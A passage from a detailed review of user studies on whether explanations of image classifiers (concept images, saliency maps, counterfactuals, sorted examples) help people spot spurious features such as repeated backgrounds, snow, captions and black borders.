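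Participants could have formed some idea of the base rate from the 640 pictures they saw during the experiment, five concept images in each of 128 trials. Because the experimenters had made the background repeat in half of the trials, these pictures would have taught participants that repeated backgrounds were ordinary.

Some participants may have thought the background was relevant. In *Beyond object identification* (2025), Müller and Schmidt found that train drivers relied heavily on context when they talked about the risk of collision. A participant who thought of real railways instead of one testing facility could have considered it reasonable for an AI to take the location into account, and so had no reason to object.

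### Judging the features instead of the model

Another explanation from Müller and Klausing is that participants answered an easier question than the one they faced. Psychologists call this substitution, and people often do it without noticing. Working out what a model represents and how this affects its decisions is difficult. It is much easier to judge whether the features in the pictures matter for danger. If participants made this substitution, they dismissed the background as unimportant without considering that the AI might have used it.

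The account fits the ratings only if participants checked whether the features they cared about matched the photograph and skipped the others. Every concept image shows a person at some distance from the tracks, so a viewer who judged only whether distance matters would have no reason to rate varied distances lower. Selective checking would explain why the rating differences shrink from distance to action and almost vanish for the background. It also explains why the warning had so little effect, because people who do not check a feature won't ask whether it is too similar.

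As support, Müller and Klausing cite the three experiments in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. Danger affected the ratings in these experiments, although participants knew that the AI could not judge danger. When the AI missed a person who was less than 40 metres away and in the area where the train would hit them, the 33 participants in each experiment gave it 36.3, 38.3 and 44.8 points. When the person was more than 80 metres away and outside that area, they gave it 81.9, 80.1 and 84.9 points.

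These ratings are for people who were hard to see, for instance because something partly hid them, and distant people also look smaller. Participants may therefore have forgiven some misses as difficult to avoid. But this cannot be the whole reason, because when the AI missed people in plain sight, ratings still depended on whether the person was in the path of the train. Distance had no significant effect in those cases. A few participants also took points off when the AI highlighted people who were obviously safe, although it had done what the instructions described.

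The experiments are good evidence that people bring their own standard to a rating, but weaker evidence that people neglect what a model uses. The participants paid attention to what the AI had done in each image and then weighed its mistakes by their consequences, as many safety engineers would. With concept images, substitution would mean specifically that viewers don't consider the model's use of a feature because the feature itself seems unimportant. An experimenter could test this by asking participants whether the AI had used the background. Participants who answer yes and still give a high rating have recognised the dependence and tolerated it, rather than substituting one question for another.

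In the person-detection experiments, many participants started from the maximum rating and took off points for mistakes, so an especially good performance earned nothing extra. This habit cannot explain why the difference was missing here. Participants who rated this way would not reward the AI for varying its backgrounds, but they could still take off points when the backgrounds repeated, and that would make the two ratings differ.

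### Constant backgrounds as an aid to comparison

Pure substitution does not easily explain the weak interactions. A feature that people ignore should not affect their ratings in any combination, yet the repeated background raised ratings when the distance varied. Müller and Klausing therefore also consider that people may have applied their experience with human explanations. People explaining a difference usually keep everything else the same. To show what makes a situation dangerous, they might take two photographs of the same stretch of track, one with a person walking towards the rails and one with a person walking away. The constant background helps the viewer focus on what matters.

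If this account is right, participants noticed the repeated background but took it for good presentation. They would have misunderstood the method, because a human explainer keeps the background constant to help the viewer, while concept images share a background because the model responds to it or because the dataset contains little else. In support, Müller and Klausing report that ratings differed more between retained and varied directions when the background stayed the same, but they call the account highly speculative.

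This account also conflicts with the idea that viewers want at least something to match. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI receives 60 points for retained directions and 50 for varied ones when the background is constant, and 56 and 50 when the background varies. The constant background widens the gap between retained and varied directions from 6 to 10 points, as the account predicts. It adds 4 points when the direction is retained and none when it varies. If viewers valued a familiar scene as compensation for a wrong direction, the gain should be larger when the direction varies.

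The reported pattern for direction therefore fits the idea of easier comparison, and the pattern for distance fits compensation. Perhaps viewers treat the two features differently, or perhaps one of the patterns is a false positive. Given the number of tests, neither pattern is strong evidence. A further experiment could test the two ideas, because they predict different results. If people regard constant backgrounds as good presentation, they should stop doing so once they know that a program picked the images automatically, with no intention of making anything clear. If they want something to match, they should still want it after learning this.

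### Why the clothing snippets had scored so badly

Differences between the examples may explain why the two railway experiments seem to disagree. In the earlier experiment, the clothing snippets received the lowest ratings of any type, but they also left out the tracks. In the later one, participants did not mind a shared background, which appeared equally often with and without each relevant feature.

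The two results agree if people penalise an AI for missing relevant features but not for additional irrelevant ones. In the earlier experiment, the clothing snippets scored 30.9 points below the precise ones. In the later experiment, varying distance, direction and action together would lower the rating by about 26 points, again assuming that the effects add up. The loss of the relevant features could therefore account for most of the clothing snippets' low rating, in which case the jeans would account for little of it. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different pictures and participants, and because a snippet without any tracks may seem worse than one that shows them at the wrong distance.

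The written reasons from the earlier experiment don't show whether participants rated the clothing snippets lower because the AI attended to clothes or because the tracks were missing. In 4.0% of all explanations, participants said that the AI had attended to a surface feature or that some feature was irrelevant, and in 2.4% they complained about missing tracks. The clothing snippets made up a fifth of the trials, so even if all these remarks were about them, at most 20% of the explanations for those snippets mentioned a surface feature or irrelevance, and at most 12% mentioned the missing tracks. Some participants clearly saw that the AI was looking at red clothes, but most gave no reason specific enough to show which fault had lowered their rating.

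Neither experiment included a set of concept images showing five people at the same distance from the tracks as the person in the photograph, walking in the same direction, and all wearing blue jeans. Such a set would separate the two faults more cleanly. If people mark the AI down only for what is missing, the jeans should not lower its rating. Müller and Klausing propose going further and showing the same person in every image, since viewers may begin to object when the images become repetitive enough.

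## Naming the features a model uses: the test with synthetic animals

The railway ratings could not show whether participants had overlooked the repeated background or had noticed and tolerated it. Asking people directly which features a model uses can separate the two. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) showed people explanations of an image classifier and asked which attributes of the pictures it used. The classifier was a real neural network, but the animals it sorted were computer-generated, so the researchers could measure which attributes it used and mark each answer right or wrong. They did not ask whether the model was fit for use, because participants in their pilot studies had approved models they knew to be biased.

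### Two animals made of eight blocks

The pictures come from Two4Two, a program that renders two imaginary animals. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) explains why the pictures are not photographs. People know too much about real animals and objects. In an earlier study, for example, some participants began to reason about horse-riding equipment. Photographs also make it hard to change the background independently of the object. A dog cut out and pasted into a bamboo forest looks artificial, which may lead participants to suspect that the background matters.

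Each animal has a spine of four blocks and two pairs of legs. One pair always stays at the end of the spine, while the other can move inwards or outwards. A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of the movable pair. Below 0.48 the animal is a "Peeky", with its legs drawn in, and above 0.52 it is a "Stretchy". Between these values both are equally likely, so even a network that reads the legs perfectly is right only half the time, which can lead it to use other features as well.

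Sixt and colleagues planted two such clues, colour and block shape. In the range where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. Away from this range, the colours gradually became evenly distributed. Block shape helped only outside the ambiguous range, where Peekies consisted mostly of cubes and Stretchies mostly of rounded blocks. The background colour and the animal's posture (how it turned and bent) had nothing to do with the class.

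The legs define the two animals, so colour and block shape are irrelevant features. A network that uses them as well as the legs overfits in Müller and Klausing's sense, although colour did carry information about the labels in this dataset.

### Measuring what the network used

A network does not necessarily learn every regularity in its training data. To find out which ones their network used, Sixt and colleagues compared its output for pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute. The output is one number, the logit. Its sign determines which of the two animals the network predicts, and its distance from zero reflects the network's certainty.

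| Attribute changed | Verdicts that flipped | Median change in output | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

R² is the share of the variation in the output that a straight-line relationship with the attribute accounts for. Making an animal redder pushed the output fairly consistently towards Stretchy, so colour has a high R². Changing the background also moved the output, but about as often towards Stretchy as away from it.

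Sixt and colleagues therefore count the legs, colour and shape as used, and the background and posture as not used. They base this division on R² alone. Bending an animal flipped almost as many verdicts as changing its blocks, and turning it moved the output more. If any feature that changes the output counts as used, the network used all six a little. A low R² rules out only a consistent, linear effect. Turning an animal might make its legs harder to read and tip a close decision either way. A participant who says that posture matters to this network would be marked wrong, even though the claim may be true.

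### Three ways to explain the same network

Each participant saw one of three explanations, always with 50 pictures in ten rows of five.

The simplest type of explanation was a grid of ordinary pictures sorted by the network's output. Its five columns ran from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy, so a viewer could look for attributes that stayed the same within a column but changed between columns. Sixt and colleagues treated this as the baseline because sorting pictures by a model's output requires no special explanation method.

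Other participants saw counterfactual explanations. These exploit the design of the network, which is invertible: researchers can run it backwards from its activations to a picture. If z is the list of activations that the network derives from a picture, its output is

f = wᵀz + b,

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Adding α times w to the activations gives

wᵀ(z + αw) + b = f + αwᵀw,

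so the researchers can choose α to reach any output they like. Running the network backwards from z + αw then shows what an animal with that output would look like. Each row of the display showed one animal altered in this way, from a clear Peeky to a clear Stretchy.

The remaining participants saw concept-based explanations. Sixt and colleagues adapted a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, which factorises a table of activations much as CRAFT does. They extracted ten concepts from a middle layer and kept the five that correlated best with the output. Each concept took up two rows, one for each direction of its influence, and each row showed five example images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

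The researchers recruited participants online, all of them fluent English speakers with academic degrees. Participants watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and the type of explanation they would see, and had to pass comprehension tests. They then answered five questions of the form "How relevant is the animal's colour for the system?" by choosing "relevant", meaning that the system uses the feature, or "irrelevant". They earned £0.40 for each correct answer.

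### Sorted pictures did about as well as counterfactuals, and concepts did worse than guessing

Sixt and colleagues first gave the grid alone to 50 people, to check that the task was not too easy. Of the 43 whose answers they kept, 86% recognised that the network used the legs, but only 49% that it used colour. The main study, which compared the three explanations, had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

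| Explanation | People | All five | Legs (used) | Colour (used) | Shape (used) | Background (not used) | Posture (not used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not significant. Counterfactuals helped more people recognise the legs and the colour, but misled more people about the background. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons of single attributes, though they corrected them for the number of tests.

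For the concepts, the paper's text gives an overall accuracy of 31.7%, but the five attributes average 32.2%. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing. Answering "not used" every time would give 40%, and answering "used" every time would give 60%. Confusion or a preference for one answer therefore cannot explain a score of 32%. Participants must have answered "used" more often for attributes the model did not use than for those it did.

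With concepts, the converted percentages show that 81% of participants said that the network used the background and 68% said that it used the posture, although it used neither. Only 46% named the legs, 32% the colour and 32% the shape, all of which the network did use.

### Whole animals under the highlighting

Participants' written justifications for each answer explain part of this failure. Many expected the method to highlight a used feature completely and consistently. One participant wrote that if the legs had mattered, the system would have highlighted just the legs and the adjoining part of the spine, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". This participant therefore concluded that the network did not use the legs. Another saw that a highlighted animal could mean the network used its colour, its shape or its rotation, but could not tell which.

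The highlighting thus had the same weakness as a saliency map, because an animal's colour covers the same pixels as its blocks, and the position of its legs is a relation between parts of its body. Sixt and colleagues had designed the dataset to include such overlaps and predicted before collecting data that concepts would do worse than the grid.

Participants did worst on the background, which overlap does not explain, because the background has a region of its own and should have been the easiest feature to rule out. The participant who was torn between colour, shape and rotation noted that in some rows the highlighting covered the animal but not the background, which suggests that in other rows it covered both. The concepts come from a layer that divides a picture into only 8 × 8 cells, so a highlighted region could easily spill over the edge of an animal. Participants who took the highlighting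 literally would have concluded that the network used the background. Sixt and colleagues do not discuss why the answers were reversed, so this explanation is a guess.

### Rules without exceptions

Colour was the hardest to recognise with the grid of the attributes the model used, partly because many participants expected every picture to support a hypothesis, as their written answers show. One rejected colour because some animals of both kinds were blue, reasoning that each kind would have its own colour if colour mattered. Most participants who reasoned in this deterministic way missed the colour bias. Others reasoned in terms of probability. One observed that Peekies were more likely to be blue, that this was "not always true", and that colour might still help the system decide.

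Probabilistic reasoning fits the network much better than deterministic reasoning does. Changing the colour left 93% of the network's classifications unchanged, because the legs usually determined them. Some Stretchies will therefore be blue even though the network uses colour, and a few such cases don't disprove that it does. Participants who reasoned deterministically also had trouble with the legs. Fourteen participants were confused by cases such as an animal with a clear leg position that the network had still classified as "unsure".

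Schüßler (spelled Schuessler in the earlier papers) discusses these answers again in his dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision* (examination version, December 2024). He regards deterministic reasoning as a serious limit on any explanation made up of individual cases, because people form a rule from the cases and expect it to hold for every classification.

The same habit could affect how people read concept images. If a model relies only partly on the background, four of its five concept images may share a background. A viewer who thinks deterministically would take the fifth as proof that the background does not matter. Müller and Klausing's railway pictures did not raise this problem, because every retained feature appeared in all five images.

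### When an unused background changes slightly

The counterfactuals misled people in a different way. Of the 62 participants who saw them, 13 were wrong about the background, according to the key. In the written answers, 29 people said the background did not change and concluded that the network did not use it. Another 21 noticed a change. Nine of them thought it was too slight to matter, but 12 took it as a sign that the network used the background, which would account for nearly all the errors.

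These participants were right that the background changed. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure the attributes of each picture and applied it to the counterfactuals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leg position changed by 0.66 on average over a full row, the block shape by 0.62 and the colour by 0.44. The background changed by only 0.045, but that was evidently enough to see. Schüßler points out that every pixel has some marginal influence on the network, so counterfactuals computed faithfully from the network will alter the background slightly. Viewers notice this because the background fills much of the picture.

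Viewers who judged by the size of the changes would also have ranked the attributes the network used in the wrong order, because shape changed more than colour but the network depended more on colour. The participants did not have to rank the attributes, since they could only answer "relevant" or "irrelevant". Asking how much each attribute mattered would have been fairer to someone who thought the background mattered a little, and would have shown whether the 12 people who were misled thought it mattered as much as the legs.

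Sixt and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals should alter only the attributes the model uses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which each counterfactual ideally changes a single concept and a set of them together reveals everything the decision depends on. Viewers would then not have to decide which of several simultaneous changes mattered.

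### What the sorted grid leaves untested

A score of 80.8% with only sorted pictures seems encouraging for example-based explanations. Schüßler concludes that such examples are more than a baseline and recommends that practitioners use them whenever possible, because they are easy to produce and don't require access to a model's internals. He advises including misclassified pictures, because people who see only correct classifications may trust a model too much.

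But a sorted grid shows which attributes correlate with the output, not which ones influence it. In this dataset, the network used all the attributes that varied with the class (legs, colour and shape) and neither of the two that did not (background and posture). A participant could therefore have answered all five questions correctly by studying labelled pictures of the animals, without any information about the network.

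The results for shape and colour suggest that many participants did rely on such visible patterns. Changing the colour flipped nearly twice as many verdicts as changing the shape, yet 93% of participants recognised that the network used shape and only 59% that it used colour. Shape was easier to spot because the clear Peekies were mostly made of cubes and the clear Stretchies of rounded blocks. The grid would have looked much the same if the network had not used shape, because the network sorted the animals mainly by their legs, and shape was correlated with the legs. Most participants would then presumably still have named shape, wrongly.

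The same problem arises with concept images that share a background because the dataset contains few others. A stricter test would need an attribute that correlates with the class but that the network does not use. Counterfactuals might do better than the grid in such a test because they are derived from the network's weights. Examples that deliberately vary unused features might also do better.

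People often missed the colour bias even when the grid showed it. In the 2021 study, 30 participants saw a larger grid of 150 pictures from a version of the dataset with biased colour and rotation. Of these participants, 83% recognised that the model used the position of the limbs, but only 43% recognised the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. This result and the 49% and 59% in the later samples suggest that only about half of attentive viewers find a subtle colour bias in sorted examples, even when told to look for biases. Schuessler and colleagues had wanted a bias that influences a model but is hard for people to see.

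### Weak concepts and missing participants

The poor result for concepts may be specific to the ones used in this experiment. Their correlations with the network's output ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so a single concept accounted for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in the output. The researchers considered labelling the examples "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy", but decided against it because the correlations were so weak that the Peeky examples would have included Stretchies. Even an ideal viewer might have learned little from such concepts. The experiment therefore can't show whether people failed to understand the concept images or the method failed to find good ones.

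Still, the researchers chose the best concepts the method produced, so a practitioner could not have shown better ones. Schüßler thinks the main problem is that the concepts did not completely and consistently highlight the features the model used. He also warns that automatically discovered concepts may not have a meaning people recognise. He cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues as a partial replication, in which they found that concepts offered no benefit over examples.

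The exclusions complicate the comparison between explanations. Sixt and colleagues replaced 145 people for reasons such as failing a comprehension test twice, skipping a video or running out of time. They then removed 48 of the 240 who finished, because their written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The results include only half of the 385 people who entered the study. The removals after completion were uneven, with 9 of 80 people removed from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactuals group and 21 from the concepts group.

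If a difficult explanation causes misunderstandings, removing the people who misunderstood it makes the explanation look better than it is. Suppose everyone removed after completion had scored 50%. With them included, scores would fall from 84.5% to 76.7% for the counterfactuals and from 80.8% to 77.3% for the grid, so the small advantage of the counterfactuals would disappear. Scores for the concepts would rise to about 37%, still far below chance. People who had no degree, had not watched the three videos and were not offered a bonus for correct answers might well do worse with all three explanations.

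### Later uses of the animals and of the question

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) extended the Two4Two program to create "Blockies", block creatures that count as ill if they show at least two of several symptoms. The 52 people in the final analysis diagnosed the creatures with the help of a real network, which was right in 28 of the 40 cases. When the task appeared more serious and more money was at stake, they took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often. Johnson showed them only the network's recommendations and left concept-based and example-based explanations to future studies. Blockies could eventually provide the stricter test, since the program lets researchers control which traits go together.

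Developers of newer concept methods still use other tasks. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw a picture with one highlighted concept and picked the matching explanation from five candidates. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers judged whether they could find a meaning in the concepts. Sixt and colleagues had already criticised matching tasks as oversimplified, because a person can recognise that two sets of pictures show the same thing without learning what the model does with it. *VisionLogic* (2025) went further by asking participants to predict how the model would classify new images, but it did not ask them which features the model used.

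Schüßler suggests trying concept bottleneck models instead, which first estimate a list of named properties and then base their decision on these alone. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes studies of such models in which experts worked on skin images and laypeople on playing cards. Names would at least remove the ambiguity that participants could not resolve when they saw the highlighted animals, since people cannot mistake "leg position" for "colour".

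## Finding one planted artefact: snow, captions and image borders

The synthetic animals were hard to interpret partly because an animal's colour and its blocks occupy the same pixels, whereas snow, a printed caption or a black border occupies its own part of the picture. Researchers planted these three features in the training data of image classifiers and tested whether people could tell that a model used them. Only the border experiment included example images. Participants in the other two saw saliency maps, but the comparison is still useful because the questions differed in how much they revealed about the answer.

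### Snow behind the wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method that hides parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. For a photograph, the explanation shows the patches that most supported the decision. To test whether such explanations expose a bad model, the researchers deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies. It was a simple classifier that used activations from an early layer of Google's Inception network, trained on only 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

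The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. Eight answers were correct; in the other two, the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

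Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned the snow and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned the snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

The paper gives only these totals, not how many students changed their minds in each direction. The totals imply that at least 13 students started to mention the snow and at most 2 stopped. Even a split of 15 to 2 would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The drop in trust is less certain. If 7 students lost trust and nobody gained it, the probability of such a split by chance is 1.6%, but if 10 lost it and 3 gained it, the probability is about 9%.

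A bigger problem is that no group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without them, especially after being asked how the algorithm worked. The jump from 12 to 25 is probably too large for that to be the only cause, but the experiment cannot show how much of it was due to the explanations.

Before the students saw any explanations, the ten photographs with their labels already worked like a set of example images. All five photographs that the classifier called "wolf" had snow or a light background, and none of the five that it called "husky" did. Two conspicuous mistakes by the classifier also pointed to this pattern. Still, fewer than half of these trained students mentioned the snow at that stage, and those who did also suggested other patterns. A similar share of people found the colour bias in the sorted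 grids of synthetic animals.

Unlike the railway participants, the students did hold the irrelevant feature against the model. Several differences could explain this. The students knew about misleading correlations from their courses, and the researchers chose them for that reason. They had also seen the model fail in exactly the way the snow would predict. And the question was whether the algorithm would work well in the real world, which asks about robustness much more directly than "How well has the AI done its job?" Even so, 25 students who mentioned the snow and 3 who trusted the classifier add up to 28, one more than took part, so at least one student recognised the flaw and trusted the model anyway. (A later experiment used huskies and wolves again, but asked people to predict the model's answers.)

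### Captions under the cabs

In the caption experiment, the researchers named the suspicious feature in their question. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed at the bottom. The researchers trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different levels of caption noise. With 0% noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab", while with 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of having its correct caption replaced by a random word such as "rabbit".

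The researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each relied on the object or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than the caption, even when the caption had always been correct in training. For cucumbers, some relied on the object and others on the caption.

Fifty online workers then judged two of the networks, one trained with 0% noise and one with 100%. Each worker saw only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two types of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the object and the caption were to the model, each on a ten-point scale. They also rated their confidence.

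The workers rated the right feature as more important only 52% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In more than half the conditions, their ratings either did not differ significantly between the two features or favoured the wrong one. For cabs, they thought the network trained with perfect captions relied mainly on the caption, although it relied mainly on the object. They saw no clear difference for the network trained with random captions, even though those captions could not help it classify the images. The workers were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

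These workers did not have to notice the caption or think of it as a possible reason, because one of the two scales was about it. Telling people which feature to suspect therefore does not make the task easy if the explanation carries too little information. The failures were due at least as much to the maps as to the viewers, because whenever one type of map led people to the right feature, the other type did not.

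### Nobody saw the concept scores

The same paper proposes a concept-based alternative called TCAV. An analyst collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and trains a simple classifier to separate their activations from those of random pictures. This gives a direction v in the space of activations. For a picture x with activations a, the sensitivity of the class score h to the concept is

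S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

which is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. For the caption experiment, the researchers derived one direction from pictures of the objects and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The resulting scores closely matched what the networks had used.

Yeh and colleagues describe this experiment in their 2022 chapter and add that users were "almost always able to predict the correct model source" when they were given TCAV scores. The original paper does not report this result. Its fifty workers saw only saliency maps, and the researchers themselves compared the TCAV scores with the networks' behaviour. Yeh and colleagues seem to have mistaken a finding about the accuracy of the scores for a finding about people. They also write that 52% of users were right,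 but in the original paper 52% is the share of judgments that were correct, and each worker made several. They describe one network as depending on the text and the other on the object, but for cabs both depended more on the object.

People would probably have done well with the TCAV scores, since they would only have needed to compare a bar marked "image" with a bar marked "caption", but this would have tested whether they can read a chart. An analyst can compute a TCAV score only for a concept they have already thought of and collected pictures for, so the method can confirm that a model uses captions if the analyst already suspects it, but is unlikely to make them suspect it in the first place.

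### A black border and labelled concepts

Participants did see concept images in the experiment that Achtibat and colleagues ran in September 2022. The researchers further trained two copies of the network VGG-16 on photographs from ImageNet. For one copy, they put a thick black border around training pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border helped to identify these classes. For the other, they put it around all the training pictures, so it was no clue to the class. The border was 9 pixels wide on 224-by-224-pixel pictures and covered about 15% of the area.

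The researchers also changed features to check which ones the networks used, and showed participants only pictures for which the answer was clear. Cropping the border away lowered the first network's output for the class by at least 20%, and by 31% on average. It changed the second network's output by less than 2%. Much of the first network's output remained without the border, so that network seems to have used the border in addition to other features. This is closer to overfitting in Müller and Klausing's sense than to a pure shortcut.

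The 125 online workers formed five groups of 25, and each group saw a different type of explanation. Four of the types were saliency maps. The fifth showed the four concepts that contributed most in a late layer, each with example images masked to show only the important region, a map of where the concept appeared in the classified picture, and a short text label. Every worker answered yes or no to whether the border had affected the prediction for 14 pictures, 7 from each network. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

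| Explanation | Correct answers (%) | Confidence (%) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with examples, maps and labels | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| SHAP | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |

The concept group did far better than the others, although it found its explanations the least clear. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident but did little better than chance. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would become significant. If they chose this number after looking at the data, their p values are too low. But the 17-point gap between the concept group and the next best group is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

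The cause of the difference is less clear. The concept group received example images, separate maps for each concept and word labels, whereas the other groups received a single map. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers, who knew which artefact they had planted, edited them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a border or frame could have revealed the artefact even without the images. To separate these influences, a study would need one group that saw the same example images without labels and another that saw only the labels.

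The maps were also weak for technical reasons. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation sometimes highlighted the border strongly even for the network that ignored it. SHAP works with larger patches of the image, and the border ran through many of them, so hiding one patch removed only a short piece of the border. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this package of concepts, maps and labels was more informative than a single map, but weak evidence about example images on their own.

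### False alarms

Workers in the concept group said the border mattered in 89.1% of the pictures where it did, but also in 27.4% of those where it did not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 47.4%. All five groups were better at recognising when the border mattered than when it did not, perhaps because a question about a black border makes people suspect that it matters.

Half of the pictures in the experiment came from the network that used the border, which is far more than an assessor should expect for any one artefact. If only one picture in ten came from such a network and people answered as they did here, the concept group would correctly flag 89 out of 1,000 pictures and wrongly flag 247, so only about 27% of its flags would be correct. With Grad-CAM, about 15% would be. The concept group's accuracy of 81% in the balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how often its flags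 would be correct in practice, although people might become more cautious once they learned that the artefact was rare.

Müller and Klausing cite the border experiment as evidence that concept-based explanations can help people detect biases. They also cite the 2021 journal version of *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017), which explains a decision with a handful of saliency maps, one for each learned concept. The experiments in the 2017 version cannot support this point, because they evaluate the maps with automatic measures and do not plant an artefact in any network. One of these measures is how much of a concept's map falls outside the box around a bird. This could alert a developer to a model that uses the background, but it does not show whether a person looking at the maps would notice.

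### Why an isolated artefact is easier to find than a repeated background

The caption and border experiments tested only whether participants could infer from an explanation what a model uses, which is one of the four steps that lead a viewer to mark a model down. Participants did not have to notice the artefact themselves, because the questions named it. They also did not have to judge whether a model should use captions or borders, or say whether they would approve one that did.

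The husky experiment tested more of these steps. Nobody mentioned snow to the students, and the question about trust required them to find the flaw and judge it. But LIME made the snow much easier to notice by showing it as a reason for the decision, so the students did not have to compare several whole scenes and work out what they had in common.

Müller and Klausing consider this the main difference from their own task. A method can cut a watermark or a border out of a picture and show it alone, so the viewer sees everything that matters in one small patch. Danger on a railway depends on relations, such as the distance between a person and the tracks, which a patch cannot show in isolation. The concept images have to show the person, the tracks and the ground between them, so they include scenery whether the model uses it or not. Viewers can detect that use only from repetition, so they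 must compare five images while also keeping track of distance, direction and action.

An isolated patch also makes the inference more reliable. A viewer who sees a masked strip of black border knows that the method selected this strip as influential, whereas whole scenes do not show which shared details mattered. Even without a mask, five black borders in a row would be harder to attribute to chance than five rural backgrounds, because such borders are rare in ordinary photographs.

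Borders and captions are also plainly not part of the scene that the camera recorded, so a viewer needs little knowledge of cabs or cucumbers to see that a border or caption should not decide the answer. Snow is a harder case because it belongs to the scene, and a viewer might reasonably think that it makes a wolf more likely. In this respect, snow is more like the railway background than borders and captions are, although the researchers tested it only on people who had studied machine learning.

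Another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests that laypeople can judge irrelevance well when they see each feature separately. A program learned to sort online posts into Christianity and atheism, partly from author names and message headers. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but only 57.3% of pages from other websites. Online workers without expertise in machine learning saw ten posts at a time, each with the ten words that had most influenced the program, and marked the words it should stop using. The researchers removed these words, retrained the program and passed it on to new workers. After three rounds, it was considerably more accurate on the other websites, which the workers had never seen. The workers also largely agreed with one another. With the better method of choosing posts, the researchers removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the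 workers had picked 174 of them.

These workers were given a list of candidates and told to look for bad ones. An assessor of a new model usually has neither kind of help, and has to think of the border before asking about it. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew about the artefact in advance, and recommend testing separately whether explanations reveal behaviour that nobody yet suspects. In blinded studies, participants do not know what may be wrong with the model.

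## Judging a model without knowing what may be wrong with it

A hospital wants to use a neural network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and an engineer has to decide whether it is ready. The network relies on a tag that the hospital puts on some X-rays, but nobody has told her this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to introduce the question of whether explanations of the finished network would alert her to the flaw.

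Researchers have put study participants in a similar position, showing them a model's answers with explanations and asking whether the model is fit for use. Unlike the workers asked about captions or black borders, these participants have to come up with the suspicious feature themselves and then decide whether it is bad enough to reject the model.

### Ready to be sold to customers?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a fictitious company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the testers through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The classifiers were versions of the network ResNet-50 that sorted dogs into ten breeds. Testers saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the model's answer and a saliency map. They rated whether the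 model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), and gave a reason. One condition used a sound model, and the other four each had a defect:

- The researchers had trained the model with random breed labels.
- They had replaced the last layer of a trained model with random numbers.
- They showed a sound model breeds that it had never seen in training.
- They had given each breed its own background in the training pictures, such as a canyon for beagles, blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees.

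The first three defects lead to wrong labels, which anyone who knows the breeds can spot without an explanation. Testers rejected these models, and most said they did so because the labels were wrong.

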